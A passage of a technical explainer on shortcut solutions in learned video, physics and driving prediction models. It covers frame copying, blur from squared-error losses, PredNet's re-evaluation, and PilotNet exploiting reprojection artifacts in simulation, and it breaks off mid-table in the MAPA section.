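# Shortcut solutions in learned video and physics prediction models

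## What predictive models are trained to do, and what counts as a shortcut

A predictor is a neural network that takes in a record of the recent past and outputs what comes next, such as the next frame of a video, the next state of a simulated fluid, or the next day's weather map. Some predictors output a single guess, and others output a probability distribution over many. Makers of robots and cars want predictors so that a machine can compare the outcomes of several actions before it takes one. Meteorologists and engineers use emulators, which are predictors trained to reproduce the output of a numerical simulation or a weather analysis with less computation. Large video generators, which turn a picture or a written prompt into a clip, also belong to this class of models.

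Most users of these models would like the network to have learned how the system works, but training only optimizes its outputs to match recordings. Rules that contain no physics can often produce a good match, for instance by copying the last frame, blurring several possible futures into one, or imitating the closest training example. Such rules are shortcuts, and researchers have found them in networks with excellent scores on the usual tests.

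### How a predictor learns

To train a predictive network, a program cuts recordings into short clips, gives the network the first frames of each clip and has it predict the next frame. A loss function expresses the mismatch between the predicted and recorded frames as a single number. For images, the simplest choice is the squared difference in brightness, averaged over all pixels. An optimization procedure changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers this number, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of clips. Nobody has to label the clips, because each one already contains the frame to be predicted.

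Predictive models are trained with several kinds of loss, all of which compare an output with a recording. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes predictors that output a single frame from predictors that output a distribution. The first kind minimizes a regression loss, such as the squared difference above, while the second learns to raise the probability of the frame that actually came next. Diffusion models, a common basis for video generators, learn to remove noise that was added to frames.

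To predict more than one step ahead, the user adds the network's predicted frame to its input, has it predict the next frame, and repeats. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes video generators the same way, with each new frame appended to the history. Small errors matter more in a rollout than in a single step because every later prediction builds on them.

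The system in front of the camera has its own rule. Write z(t) for its state at time t, meaning everything about the present that bears on the future. The dynamics F take this state, and any action a(t), to the next state. A camera or instrument R turns the state into the frame or measurement x(t) that the recording holds:

z(t+1) = F(z(t), a(t))

x(t) = R(z(t))

A simple example is a motorized cart on a straight track, filmed from the side. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, and the action is a push a from the motor. In suitable units, each step adds the push to the velocity and then the new velocity to the position, so F(p, v, a) = (p + v + a, v + a). R renders the state as an image. One image shows p but not v, so a predictor needs at least two frames to work out v. An action-conditioned predictor also receives the push a(t). A predictor trained on passive video, with no record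 of the pushes, has to average over the possible pushes.

The squared-error loss for the cart is the average of |x̂(t+1) − x(t+1)|², where x̂ is the predicted frame. It does not include z or F. It also weights every pixel equally, so if the cart covers 2 percent of the picture, 98 percent of the terms in the average come from a wall that never moves.

Some predictors turn each frame into a latent representation, an internal numerical code, and predict the next code instead of the next frame's pixels. This can free them from having to predict the wall, but the loss still doesn't include F, and a new shortcut becomes possible. As Zhu points out, if an encoder gives every frame the same code, the next code is perfectly predictable but useless. Designers therefore add terms to the loss that keep the codes distinct.

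### What a faithful world model would be

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment evolves, often given actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) popularized the term. The paper split an artificial agent into a large network that learned to represent and predict the environment and a small controller that learned to act with the network's help. Researchers have used the term loosely since. When the organizers of a 2025 workshop on world models asked a panel of prominent researchers to define it, the answers differed substantially, according to the blog post *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*. The term does not imply accuracy, so a network that predicts street scenes badly is still a world model.

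What people usually hope for is a faithful world model, one whose predictions follow the true dynamics also where the training data did not reach and when someone deliberately changes something. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, make this exact for models that predict in a latent representation. Write c(t) for the code that the network computes from the frames and actions so far, and F̂ for its learned rule for moving the code one step forward. The model is faithful if, once it has received some minimum number of frames, two conditions hold:

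1. F̂(c(t), a(t)) = c(t+1). Predicting the next code gives the same result as letting the real system take its step and encoding what the camera then shows.
2. Two moments with the same code have the same state z, so the code loses nothing about the state.

A constant code meets the first condition but not the second, while a code that stores p and v perfectly but is paired with a bad rule for stepping them forward meets only the second. The conditions are demanding because both must hold from every starting state and for every sequence of actions, including those not in the recordings. A real network is unlikely to satisfy an exact equality everywhere, so in practice faithfulness is a matter of degree and applies over a stated range of situations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider exclude video generators from their definition as a different kind of model, but the first condition still has a natural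 counterpart for them. The predicted frame should match the one the real system would have produced, including from starting points not in the training videos.

### Shortcuts, and the case of texture

The word "shortcut" comes from work on deep networks in general, with image classifiers as the main example. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions because they are not the rules people intended. Their toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it had learned to classify by position, so its accuracy dropped to chance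 when the shapes were moved.

New pictures with the training layout are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same range as the training data. Pictures with the shapes in other positions are out-of-distribution. An in-distribution test can detect a network that has merely memorized its training pictures, but it cannot distinguish between rules based on position, shape, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), because all of these rules give the right answer on such pictures.

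Nothing in the star and moon pictures shows that shape is the correct rule, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Physics prediction has a clearer intended rule, F, which a simulator's programmers can write down when the data come from that simulator. Nobody can write down all of F for street video, but partial checks are still possible, such as whether a parked car is still there after being out of view.

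The best-known shortcut in real photographs concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, on pictures with the outline of one object and the surface of another. Given a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50, a widely used network, ranked "Indian elephant" first. Over the whole set, counting only answers that matched one of the two cues, ResNet-50 chose texture 77.9 percent of the time, while human observers chose shape 95.9 percent of the time. Local detail was enough for a respectable score on ImageNet, where a network limited to patches of nine by nine pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of the test pictures. The ResNet-50 architecture could also use shape, but the original data had not required it.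 When the group retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer gave the label away, its share of shape answers rose from 22 to 81 percent.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the altered pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the human subjects answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture away, but only 28 percent when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76 percent in the shuffled condition. On this evidence, the network's shortcut was to rely on small pieces of outline more than on surface texture,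 but its cues were still more fragile than a person's.

Texture bias is now a historical example, since newer image models have narrowed the gap. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62 percent in Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) covers 25 vision transformers, a later type of network, and in most of them the division between object and background remained readable after random textures replaced the real ones.

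### When does a low error show that the network learned F?

*WoW* (2025), a paper on world models for machines that act in the physical world, claims that minimizing prediction error "compels the model to internalize physical laws, object permanence, and causal relationships". A serious argument for this claim is that video prediction requires much more information than a simple classification. Many rules can produce a choice between star and moon, which is a single bit. But a video frame holds hundreds of thousands of numbers, and over enough varied scenes, F itself may be the only compact rule that predicts them all correctly.

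A model can predict the cart's recorded motion perfectly without learning the true rule. Suppose that in every recording the driver brakes gently, in proportion to speed, so that a = −0.1v. The true rule for the next velocity is v + a, but two false rules fit the recordings equally well: 0.9v, which ignores the motor, and 0.8v − a, which reverses the motor's effect. All three predict every recorded frame without error, so more footage of the same driver would not help to tell them apart. They give different predictions if the cart starts at v = 1 and the motor pushes it forward with a = 0.5. The true velocity becomes 1.5, while the false rules give 0.9 and 0.3.

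This problem is called non-identifiability, and it affects the hidden state as well as the dynamics. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) start from the known result that if the map from hidden variables to images can be any sufficiently flexible curved function, many different sets of hidden variables fit the same images equally well. Something other than the data must then determine which set the network learns. They prove that a preference for simple functions can do this if the network must solve many tasks and those tasks tend to be simple functions of the true variables. With only one task, in their setting, a solution that computes the hidden variables first is never simpler than a direct one. It is debatable whether next-frame prediction counts as one task or many, and much of the optimism about large video models depends on its being many.

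*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a predictor that receives actions recovers both the true state (up to a rotation or reflection of its coordinates) and the average effect of every action. The proof assumes that the hidden dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise, that each observation determines the full state, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. The true state variables must also be more predictable than any nonlinear function of them, and the actions must still vary in every direction once the state is known.

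For the braking driver this variance is zero. If the driver's hand trembles with a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance becomes 0.0001. The rule 0.9v then has a mean squared error of 0.0001 in velocity, which is small enough to go unnoticed. A push that departs from the driver's habit by one unit produces a squared error of 1, ten thousand times as large. Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove a general version, in which the error on unfamiliar actions can exceed the training error by a factor inversely proportional to the variance. Their assumptions are strict, and a single photograph of the cart violates one of them because it does not determine the velocity. But the need for varied actions does not depend on those details. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that use world models. It argues that a model can be exact on everything recorded while all the remaining uncertainty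 is about actions that nobody tried, and that only intervention can then supply the missing information.

A low error on recorded data therefore needs other evidence beside it. Researchers have five main ways to get some:

- They compare the predictor with a trivial rule, most often the persistence baseline, which forecasts that nothing changes. A small error means little if repeating the last frame does almost as well.
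- They change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, restore a simulator to exactly the same state, run different actions from it and check whether the predictions differ in the way the outcomes do.
- They extrapolate, by giving the predictor a faster cart or a heavier one than any in its training data.
- They run a closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs change what it receives next. An open-loop test only replays recorded data, so a driving network never has to deal with the results of its own steering.
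- They read the network's internals, usually with a probe, a small model trained to recover a quantity such as velocity or force from the latent representation.

Changing only one factor is especially important for video generators that take written prompts. Wang and colleagues observe that a generated apple may fall because of what the network learned about the scene's dynamics or simply because the prompt mentioned falling.

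The need to examine a model's internals is clearest when its predictions are perfect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, imagine a program that correctly predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, contrasts an object's color, which is visible in every frame, with friction, which only motion over time reveals. A network's total loss does not show which of the two it has learned.

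Probes can mislead too. If a simple function can compute the quantity directly from the raw input, finding it in the network is little evidence of what the network learned. Li and colleagues call a world model learned only if no such function exists. A network may also encode a quantity without using it to make predictions. To test whether it is used, experimenters alter the network's internal representation of the quantity and check whether the output changes accordingly.

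## Frame predictors that copy or blur

Some early video predictors returned the last frame almost unchanged, while others blurred everything that moved into a gray smear. Both faults were visible in the output, but such frames can still score well under a pixel loss.

### Copying the last frame

If a white square of 5 by 5 pixels moves one pixel to the right at every step across a black frame of 64 by 64 pixels, a predictor that repeats the last frame misses only the column of five pixels that turns white in front of the square and the column of five that turns black behind it. The other 4,086 pixels are correct. With black as 0 and white as 1, the mean squared error is 10/4,096, or 0.0024.

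Video researchers usually convert this mean squared error (MSE) into the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels for brightness between 0 and 1. Higher is better, and halving the error adds about 3 dB. Copying scores 26 dB here. A predictor that deletes the square gets 25 pixels wrong and still scores 22 dB. One that moves the square one pixel in the wrong direction gets 20 pixels wrong and scores 23 dB, less than copying. So early in training, a network that can't reliably estimate the direction lowers its loss by leaving the square where it is. Learning the motion afterwards corrects only 10 of the 4,096 pixels.

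The score also depends on the frame rate. If the recording kept only every fifth frame, the square would move five pixels per step, copying would get 50 pixels wrong, and its PSNR would fall to 19 dB, although the motion is the same. A PSNR of 26 dB therefore means little without the persistence baseline, which is the score copying gets on the same footage. Forecasters often combine the model's error with the error from copying into a skill score, 1 − E(model)/E(copy), which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as copying, and negative for one that is worse. The baseline is easy to beat on video from a moving car, where nearly every pixel changes, and hard to beat on video from a fixed camera.

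### Averaging over possible futures

Now let the square jump five pixels to the left or to the right with equal chance, and let the earlier frames contain no hint of which. The next brightness Y of any one pixel is then uncertain, but the predictor has to output a single number c. Write Y − c as (Y − E[Y]) + (E[Y] − c) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

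The variance does not depend on c, so the expected error is smallest when c equals the mean, E[Y]. The loss for a whole frame is the sum of one such term per pixel, so the best frame is the pixel-by-pixel mean of all futures compatible with the past. For the jumping square, this is a black frame with two half-bright squares, a picture that never occurs in the recordings. The table compares its total error, averaged over the two outcomes, with that of some alternatives.

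| Predicted frame | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| A half-bright square in both places | 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 |
| A full square in one of the places | (0 + 50)/2 = 25 | (0 + 50)/2 = 25 |
| No square | 25 | 25 |
| The last frame again | 50 | 50 |

Suppose a white square on a black background is equally likely to land in either of two separate places. A frame with a gray square in both places is impossible, but its expected squared error is half that of a sharp guess at one place. Leaving the square out has the same expected squared error as the sharp guess. Absolute error, the other common pixel loss, favors the median instead of the mean. With two equally likely places, every brightness between black and white gives the same expected absolute error at the affected pixels. With three, each of those pixels is black in two futures out of three, so the median is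 black and the best prediction leaves out the square. Averaging over possible futures also smooths the maps in learned weather forecasts.

### Penalizing blur, and moving pixels instead of repainting them

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, made the argument about two equally likely values and tried to reduce the blur by adding terms to the training loss. Their network received four frames and predicted the fifth. One added loss compared the brightness differences between neighboring pixels in the predicted and the real frame, which penalizes soft edges. Another was an adversarial loss, for which a second network, the discriminator, learned to tell real continuations from generated ones. The predictor's loss fell when the discriminator mistook its output for a real continuation. For the jumping square, a discriminator can easily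 learn to reject two half-bright squares, because no recording contains them, but it accepts a frame with one full square in either position. Since the adversarial loss does not tie the output to the frame that actually came next, Mathieu and colleagues kept a squared-error term and gave the adversarial term a weight of 0.05.

The networks were trained on sports videos and tested on 378 clips of human actions. Only the areas that moved were scored, because still pixels are trivial to predict. On the next frame, the squared-error network reached 27.6 dB, one decibel less than copying the previous frame. The best combination of losses, after further training on action clips, reached 32.0 dB. A baseline that estimated how each part of the image was moving (its optical flow) and continued that motion reached 31.6 dB. Over whole frames, copying beat every network, with 30.0 dB against 29.6 dB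 for the best of them.

The network lost to copying on a score computed from squared error, even though it was trained on squared error. By the formula above, no rule can beat the true mean on average, and the network could have learned to copy. So the formula explains only part of the blur in these pictures. The rest arose because the network was far from the minimum of its loss on the test clips. It had trained on other videos, and it had to regenerate every detail of the scene, including the parts that stayed the same.

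Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, removed the need to repaint. In the simplest version of their design, the network outputs a small grid of weights m for each pixel, which add up to 1. The new pixel is a weighted average of old pixels nearby:

x̂(t+1)[i, j] = Σ m(k, l) · x(t)[i − k, j − l]

The sum runs over shifts k and l of at most two pixels. If all the weight is at k = l = 0, the pixel keeps its value. If all the weight is at k = 1, the pixel takes the value of its left neighbor, so an object moves one pixel to the right with its texture intact. Other versions output ten motions for the whole picture and a mask that assigns each pixel to one or several of them. All versions have a mask for background copied directly from the last frame. Copying the still parts then takes very little learning, and most of the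 remaining error comes from things that move. A network can still copy everything, but predicting motion is the main way to lower the loss further.

The training data consisted of 57,000 recorded sequences of ten robot arms pushing hundreds of objects around in bins. The network received the commanded gripper positions as actions. Finn and colleagues then gave it a single image of unfamiliar objects and varied the action. With no action it predicted no motion, and with an action 150 percent larger than the recorded one it predicted larger movements, including those of the objects. This is good evidence that the network used the actions, though Finn and colleagues compared the predictions by eye and did not check whether the objects moved the right distance. The network also outperformed networks that generated each frame from scratch, by a wider margin on objects absent from the training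 data. The loss was still squared error, and weights divided between a step left and a step right produce a faint copy of the object on each side. Finn and colleagues say that their model "encodes uncertainty as blur".

### PredNet and its re-evaluation

*Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016) introduced PredNet, which became a standard baseline for video prediction. Each of its stacked layers predicts its own input and passes on only the difference between the prediction and the input, an idea taken from a theory of how the brain processes visual input. Lotter and colleagues argued that predicting future frames accurately "requires at least an implicit model of the objects" in the scene.

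"Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning", which introduced PredNet, compared it with copying the last frame. After training on about 41,000 frames filmed from a car in Germany, PredNet had a mean squared error of 0.0031 on dashboard video from Los Angeles, 61 percent lower than the 0.0080 for copying. On computer-generated faces rotating at constant speed, its error was 88 percent lower than copying's. On Human3.6M, a set of videos of people performing everyday actions indoors, PredNet's next-frame predictions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.9 dB, where higher is better. Copying reached 32.0 dB, Finn and colleagues' network 42.1 dB, and a network similar to that of Mathieu and colleagues 26.7 dB.

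As a control, Lotter and colleagues shuffled the order of the input frames. PredNet's output became blurry and mostly resembled the previous frame, which suggests that it needed continuous motion to predict well and otherwise tended to copy. They also trained a linear readout on the network's internal state to estimate the car's steering angle. With 1,000 labeled examples, the readout explained 74 percent of the variance. Because steering shifts the whole picture sideways, this result shows that PredNet represented image motion but is weaker evidence that it represented objects.

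Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, repeated the comparison with copying on harder footage. They used Something-Something, a collection of 220,000 home videos of people handling objects, with 174 labels as specific as "pretending to put something on a table". The clips contain many still frames, and the motion often starts abruptly. The team trained ten versions of PredNet with different depths, image sizes and frame rates, and reported most scores as improvements over copying the last frame. They added a measure that multiplies the prediction's similarity to the true next frame by its dissimilarity from the last frame, so a pure copy scores zero.

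PredNet's predictions depended on the motion in the clip. If the previous two frames contained no motion, it copied the last frame. If an object was moving smoothly, it shifted the object along its path. If the motion was abrupt or could continue in several ways, as with a thumb that might go up, go down or stay put, it blurred the region. At very high frame rates, where little changes between frames, and at low rates, where the changes are abrupt, Rane and colleagues found that the network only copied.

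They attribute the blur to squared error, which rewards averaging, but PredNet's loss, as Lotter and colleagues describe it, amounts to an absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median. The median explains the copying even better than the mean would. If a pixel keeps its present value in more than half of the futures compatible with the past, the median is that value, so copying it is optimal.

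PredNet also did poorly in rollouts, going back to copying after two steps of being fed its own predictions. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the network inferring motion from the difference between successive input frames. When its own predictions replace real frames, this difference shrinks, and the input looks like a scene where motion has stopped. A network that carried velocity forward as part of its state, as the rule for the cart on its track does, would not need new evidence of motion at every step.

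They also tested whether PredNet's internal features helped with recognizing the actions, as they should if the network had learned about objects and their movements by predicting frames. An extended version that predicted frames and labels together identified the right action in 28 percent of clips, compared with 51 percent for the best system at the time. Its predicted frames were also worse than the original PredNet's.

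### Sampling one future at a time

A network can avoid averaging possible futures by outputting one of them per run. In the stochastic predictors of the late 2010s, the network receives a random code along with the past frames. During training, a helper network computes this code from the true next frame. For the jumping square, the code can carry the only missing information, whether the square jumps left or right, so the predictor can learn to draw a full square in the correct place. A penalty keeps the codes close to what a second helper network can infer from the past frames alone, and this second network supplies the code at test time.

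Villegas, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, enlarged such a predictor to the limit of their hardware and left out the specialized components for moving pixels that Finn and colleagues had used. Human raters judged the largest version more realistic than the smallest for 96 percent of the Human3.6M clips and 99 percent of the driving clips. But when Villegas and colleagues scored the Human3.6M predictions frame by frame, repeating the last observed frame clearly beat every network they had trained, even though they generated 100 futures per clip with each network and counted only the one closest to the recording.

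PredNet had beaten copying on the same collection, but only for the next frame, while these networks had to predict 25 frames in a row. Villegas and colleagues conclude that frame-by-frame scores are unreliable when much of the picture never moves. In such videos, small errors in the wall and floor outweigh a well-predicted person. Their own scoring method takes the best of 100 samples, which hardly tests the predicted probabilities. If the square jumps left half of the time, a model that gives this outcome only a 10 percent chance will still almost always produce it at least once in 100 samples, failing about 3 times in 100,000.

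Diffusion models also produce sharp frames, although they are often trained on squared error. When the noise is heavy, the best estimate for the jumping square is still two half-bright squares. But the sampling procedure moves only slightly toward that estimate before the network makes a new one from the cleaner picture. This picture is a little closer to one of the two outcomes, so the new estimate is brighter on that side. Each estimate is still an average, but over fewer and fewer possibilities, and after many steps a single bright square remains.

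Pixel error penalizes this improvement. If a diffusion model has learned the distribution of possible futures exactly, its sample and the real future are independent draws from that distribution, and the expected squared difference between them is twice the variance. For the jumping square this is 25, while the blurry mean has an expected error of 12.5, so a perfect sampler scores 3 dB lower than a blur. Sharp samples removed the most visible sign of a bad prediction, but their motion can still be wrong. A model that always moved the square three pixels upward would produce frames as crisp as the correct ones. Mathieu and colleagues had already seen this with the adversarial loss, where long rollouts stayed realistic but did "not look like anything close to the ground truth". A model can even produce a plausible video without using all of its input. In *World Models as Native Latent Action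 Models* (2026), a pretrained model continued the first frame and ignored a newly added signal about the motion.

Measures of appearance and motion can also rank real systems differently. In *Inertial Video World Models*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several action-conditioned predictors on 1,024 clips of a robot arm, using a separate network to estimate the optical flow in the predicted and recorded videos. RLVR-World's frames were closer to the recordings (21.95 dB) than those of Vid2World (21.32 dB), a predictor based on a video diffusion model. But in the areas that moved in the recordings, the direction of Vid2World's motion was more accurate, by about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Almost all of the test clips were in RLVR-World's training data, which may have raised its frame score.

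### Copying by design in 2026

Gao and colleagues designed their predictor, InertialWorld, on the basis that most of a scene persists from one frame to the next. They argue that models that generate each frame from scratch introduce small errors into things that have not changed, and that these errors build up over a rollout. InertialWorld stores a description of the scene as a fixed grid and 16 movable patches of content. At each step it moves the stored content according to the action, predicts the complete next frame, and then overwrites the stored content only where a learned gate opens. If the predicted motion is zero, the moving step leaves the stored content unchanged. In one 64-step rollout of a robot handling a drawer, the gate was open by about 2 percent on average, mostly around the gripper and in areas that had just come into view.

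InertialWorld reached 24.37 dB on the robot clips, more than 2 dB above the best of the other systems. The main comparison contains only learned models, and a last-frame copy would have been a useful addition because so little of these scenes moves. Gao and colleagues do address this problem in other ways, by measuring the flow error and its direction, and the picture quality in moving areas only. InertialWorld came first on all of these. They also trained four versions of the model under matched conditions and tracked visible content late in the clip. The error was 0.514 with no memory, 0.441 with an ordinary recurrent memory, 0.425 with the grid alone, and 0.415 with the grid plus movable patches that carry content along. So nearly three quarters of the gain came from having a recurrent memory at all, and about a tenth came from the patches.

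Another test ran robot controllers on video generated by each model and compared their success rates with those of real robots. InertialWorld's rates differed from the real ones by 15 percentage points on average, WorldGym's by 21, Vid2World's by 29 and RLVR-World's by 32. WorldGym came second here despite having the worst score of all on direction of motion, so even a score that ignores the still background is not enough to determine how useful a model will be.

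*DDP-WM* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of copying that lowers the prediction error but ruins the model for planning. Its predictor works on codes from DINOv2, a pretrained image network that produces a code for each small patch of the picture. In the main task, a robot has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. A planner tries out many action sequences in the model and prefers those whose predicted final codes are closest to the codes of the goal picture. An existing model, DINO-WM, recomputes the code of every patch at every step. Since few patches change, Yin and colleagues first tried to predict only those and copy the codes of the rest.

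Over five steps of open-loop prediction, this simple version got an average of 427 pixels wrong, compared with 524 for DINO-WM. But the robot succeeded in only 62 percent of attempts with the simple version and 90 percent with DINO-WM. The robot did worse because the simple version copies codes, and DINOv2 computes each patch's code from the whole picture. The code of an empty piece of table changes slightly when the block moves elsewhere, so a copied code is slightly wrong even where the copied pixels are perfect. When Yin and colleagues varied the last action in small steps, the planner's measure of distance from the goal rose and fell erratically, and the planner got stuck in false minima.

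They then added a small module that updates the background codes based on the predicted foreground. Success rose to 90 percent, and to 98 percent when the planner also compared only the regions where the current picture differed from the goal. The pixel error fell much less, from 427 to 361. The simple version broke the first condition for a faithful latent model, that the predicted next code must equal the code of the real next frame. Its errors were small and spread over many places, so they could not be detected from a pixel score.

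The complete model needs about a ninth of DINO-WM's computation per step on this task. On recordings of real robots, Yin and colleagues report that their model gets slightly better action scores than a dense model (47.9 against 46.5) and runs more than four times as fast. The part of the network that selects changing patches treats changes of light and people walking in the background as static. This is sensible for pushing a block but would be a serious fault in a robot that has to avoid people.

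### When copying and blurring count as shortcuts

A network that has learned the intended rule may still produce blur, so blur is often not a shortcut. Even if a network has learned the dynamics of the jumping square exactly, including both landing places and their odds, it must output two half-bright squares to minimize squared error. It needs everything it has learned to put them in the right places. The output is correct for the loss, but the loss is badly chosen. Its optimum is an average of the possible frames, when most users want one possible frame. Changing the loss, or having the network output samples, can remove such blur without teaching the network anything more about motion.

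Blur is a fault when the past frames, or the action, already determine what comes next. Experimenters can test whether blur comes from missing information by supplying that information. If the network is given the direction of the square's jump, the two faint squares should become one bright square on the correct side. Finn and colleagues did an informal version of this check when they tried larger and smaller robot actions.

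When the square moves steadily, by contrast, the last two frames determine the next one. The true rule has a loss of zero, so squared error is a suitable loss. A network that copies the last frame stops at an error of 0.0024 because the remaining error is so small that it gives training only a weak signal to learn the motion. Its error grows fivefold if the square moves five pixels per step. Copying here is a shortcut in the full sense, and a sharper output would not fix it. Footage with more continuous movement helped, as did designs that carry still content forward automatically.

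If a hand in real footage rests on a table for most of a clip and then moves at an unpredictable moment, the last frame is the best forecast for nearly every step. Rane and colleagues call copying "statistically beneficial" on such data. The same PredNet design learned to continue the motion in driving videos, so its copying on hand videos reflects the training data at least as much as the network.

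PredNet's rollouts are harder to justify. An object that has moved smoothly for several frames will usually keep moving for a few more, but PredNet stopped it after two. Rane and colleagues also trained versions to predict several steps ahead, and these did only slightly better, so training on one step at a time cannot have been the only cause.

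## Driving networks that rely on simulator artifacts or their own past motion

A driving network outputs a path instead of a picture. It uses camera images to predict where a human driver would take the car over the next few seconds, and a controller then steers along that path. Its training recordings pair each image with what the driver did next. On the road, the network's mistakes change where the car goes, so the next image may show a view that no human driver recorded.

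Human drivers mostly keep near the middle of the lane, so recordings contain few examples of returning to it. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test in which a small wheeled robot followed a path for a few tens of meters and then drifted off. Its training images included views from the side of the path, but none in which the robot pointed in the wrong direction. When the team added rotated views, each paired with the steering that would correct the error, the robot stayed on the path. The team made these views by warping ordinary frames, so nobody had to drive the robot into those positions.

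### How reprojection marks an image

Reprojection computes how a recorded scene would look from a camera in a slightly different place. Doing this correctly requires the distance to every point in the picture. NVIDIA's team had no such distances and assumed that everything below the horizon was flat ground. Suppose the camera is at height h above the road and has a focal length of f pixels. A point on the road at distance Z then appears y = fh/Z pixels below the horizon. If the car moves sideways by s, the point moves the other way in the image by

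fs/Z = (s/h)·y

Distance no longer appears in the formula. Each row of the image shifts in proportion to how far it is below the horizon, and everything above the horizon stays fixed. This is exact for a flat road.

The formula is wrong for a utility pole. All parts of the pole are about equally far away, so they should all slide by the same amount. The formula instead moves the base and leaves the part at the horizon in place, so the lower part of the pole leans at an angle whose tangent is s/h, the shift divided by the camera's height. With a camera 1.5 m above the road, a shift of 0.5 m tilts every pole by 18 degrees, and a shift of 1 m by 34 degrees. The poles lean toward the side the car moved to, and the angle does not depend on their distance. A single pole is therefore enough to work out how far the software shifted the picture, and in which direction.

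To simulate views from a shifted camera, comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, estimates a depth for every pixel instead of assuming a flat world. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) lists the remaining faults: the depth estimates are noisy, the software has to fill in surfaces that the original camera could not see, and lights and reflections do not change as they should. These faults grow as the simulated viewpoint moves farther from the original camera, so the team typically keeps the shift below 4 m.

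A reprojective simulator repeats this warping in a closed loop. The network receives an image and outputs a path, the simulated car moves along the path, and the software warps a nearby recorded frame to match the car's new position. The images come from real roads, so nobody has to draw realistic streets, but the warping leaves artifacts in each image that reflect how it was shifted.

A network can use this distortion to score well without looking at the lane. Suppose the training target is the path the human drove. For an image shifted 0.5 m to the right, the correct output is a path that leads 0.5 m back to the left, whatever the road looks like. In the simulator, the same rule steers the car toward the human's recorded path, where the distortion disappears. Since the human kept to the lane, the simulated car does too. Images from a real road contain no such distortion, so the rule cannot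 guide the car there.

### PilotNet improves in simulation and gets worse on the road

PilotNet was NVIDIA's research system for steering a car with a single front camera. Early versions drove about 10 km between human takeovers on a New Jersey highway, and the best 2020 version averaged about 500 km on highways. Because road tests are slow and hard to repeat, the team compared most versions in its reprojective simulator, the Augmented Resimulator. The main score was the mean distance between failures, defined as a wheel touching a lane boundary.

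For a time, improvements in the simulator matched improvements on the road. In mid-2019, the team had more training data and had adjusted the network's architecture and how they sampled the data. The distance between failures kept rising in the simulator, but the real car became less stable.

The first clue came from a test that accidentally included some recordings of a human changing lanes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in these clips. Following the lane markings would have kept them in the original lane, but steering toward the least distorted image would take them wherever the recording car went.

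Bojarski and colleagues blame part of the problem on their own tuning, because repeatedly choosing the settings with the best simulator score favored networks that exploited the distortion. Testing on fresh recordings would not have exposed this, since the simulator warps those in the same way. Rendering poles and trees more accurately might not have fixed the problem, because the team saw the same behavior on synthetic images of a perfectly flat world. They suspect that the networks also picked up pixel-level traces of the warping that people cannot see.

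### The two-drive test

To measure the effect, the team recorded the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice. A human drove close to the left edge of the lane the first time and close to the right edge the second time. The network then drove both recordings in the simulator. A network that steers by the lane should take the same position in it each time, while one that steers by the distortion should move left in the first run and right in the second.

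The team named the effect "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA. Write n(L) and n(R) for the network's average offset from the lane center in the two runs, with left as positive, and m for the mean of these two numbers. Write d(L) and d(R) for the human driver's offsets. The score is

MAPA = ½ · |(n(L) − m)/d(L) + (n(R) − m)/d(R)| × 100%

If the human drove equally far from the center on both sides, the formula reduces to the distance between the network's two paths divided by the distance between the human's two paths. The table shows the result for four possible networks, with the human 1 m left of center in the first run and 1 m right in the second.

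| Network's behavior | n(L) | n(R) | MAPA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the center | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Drives 0.3 m left of center in both runs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |
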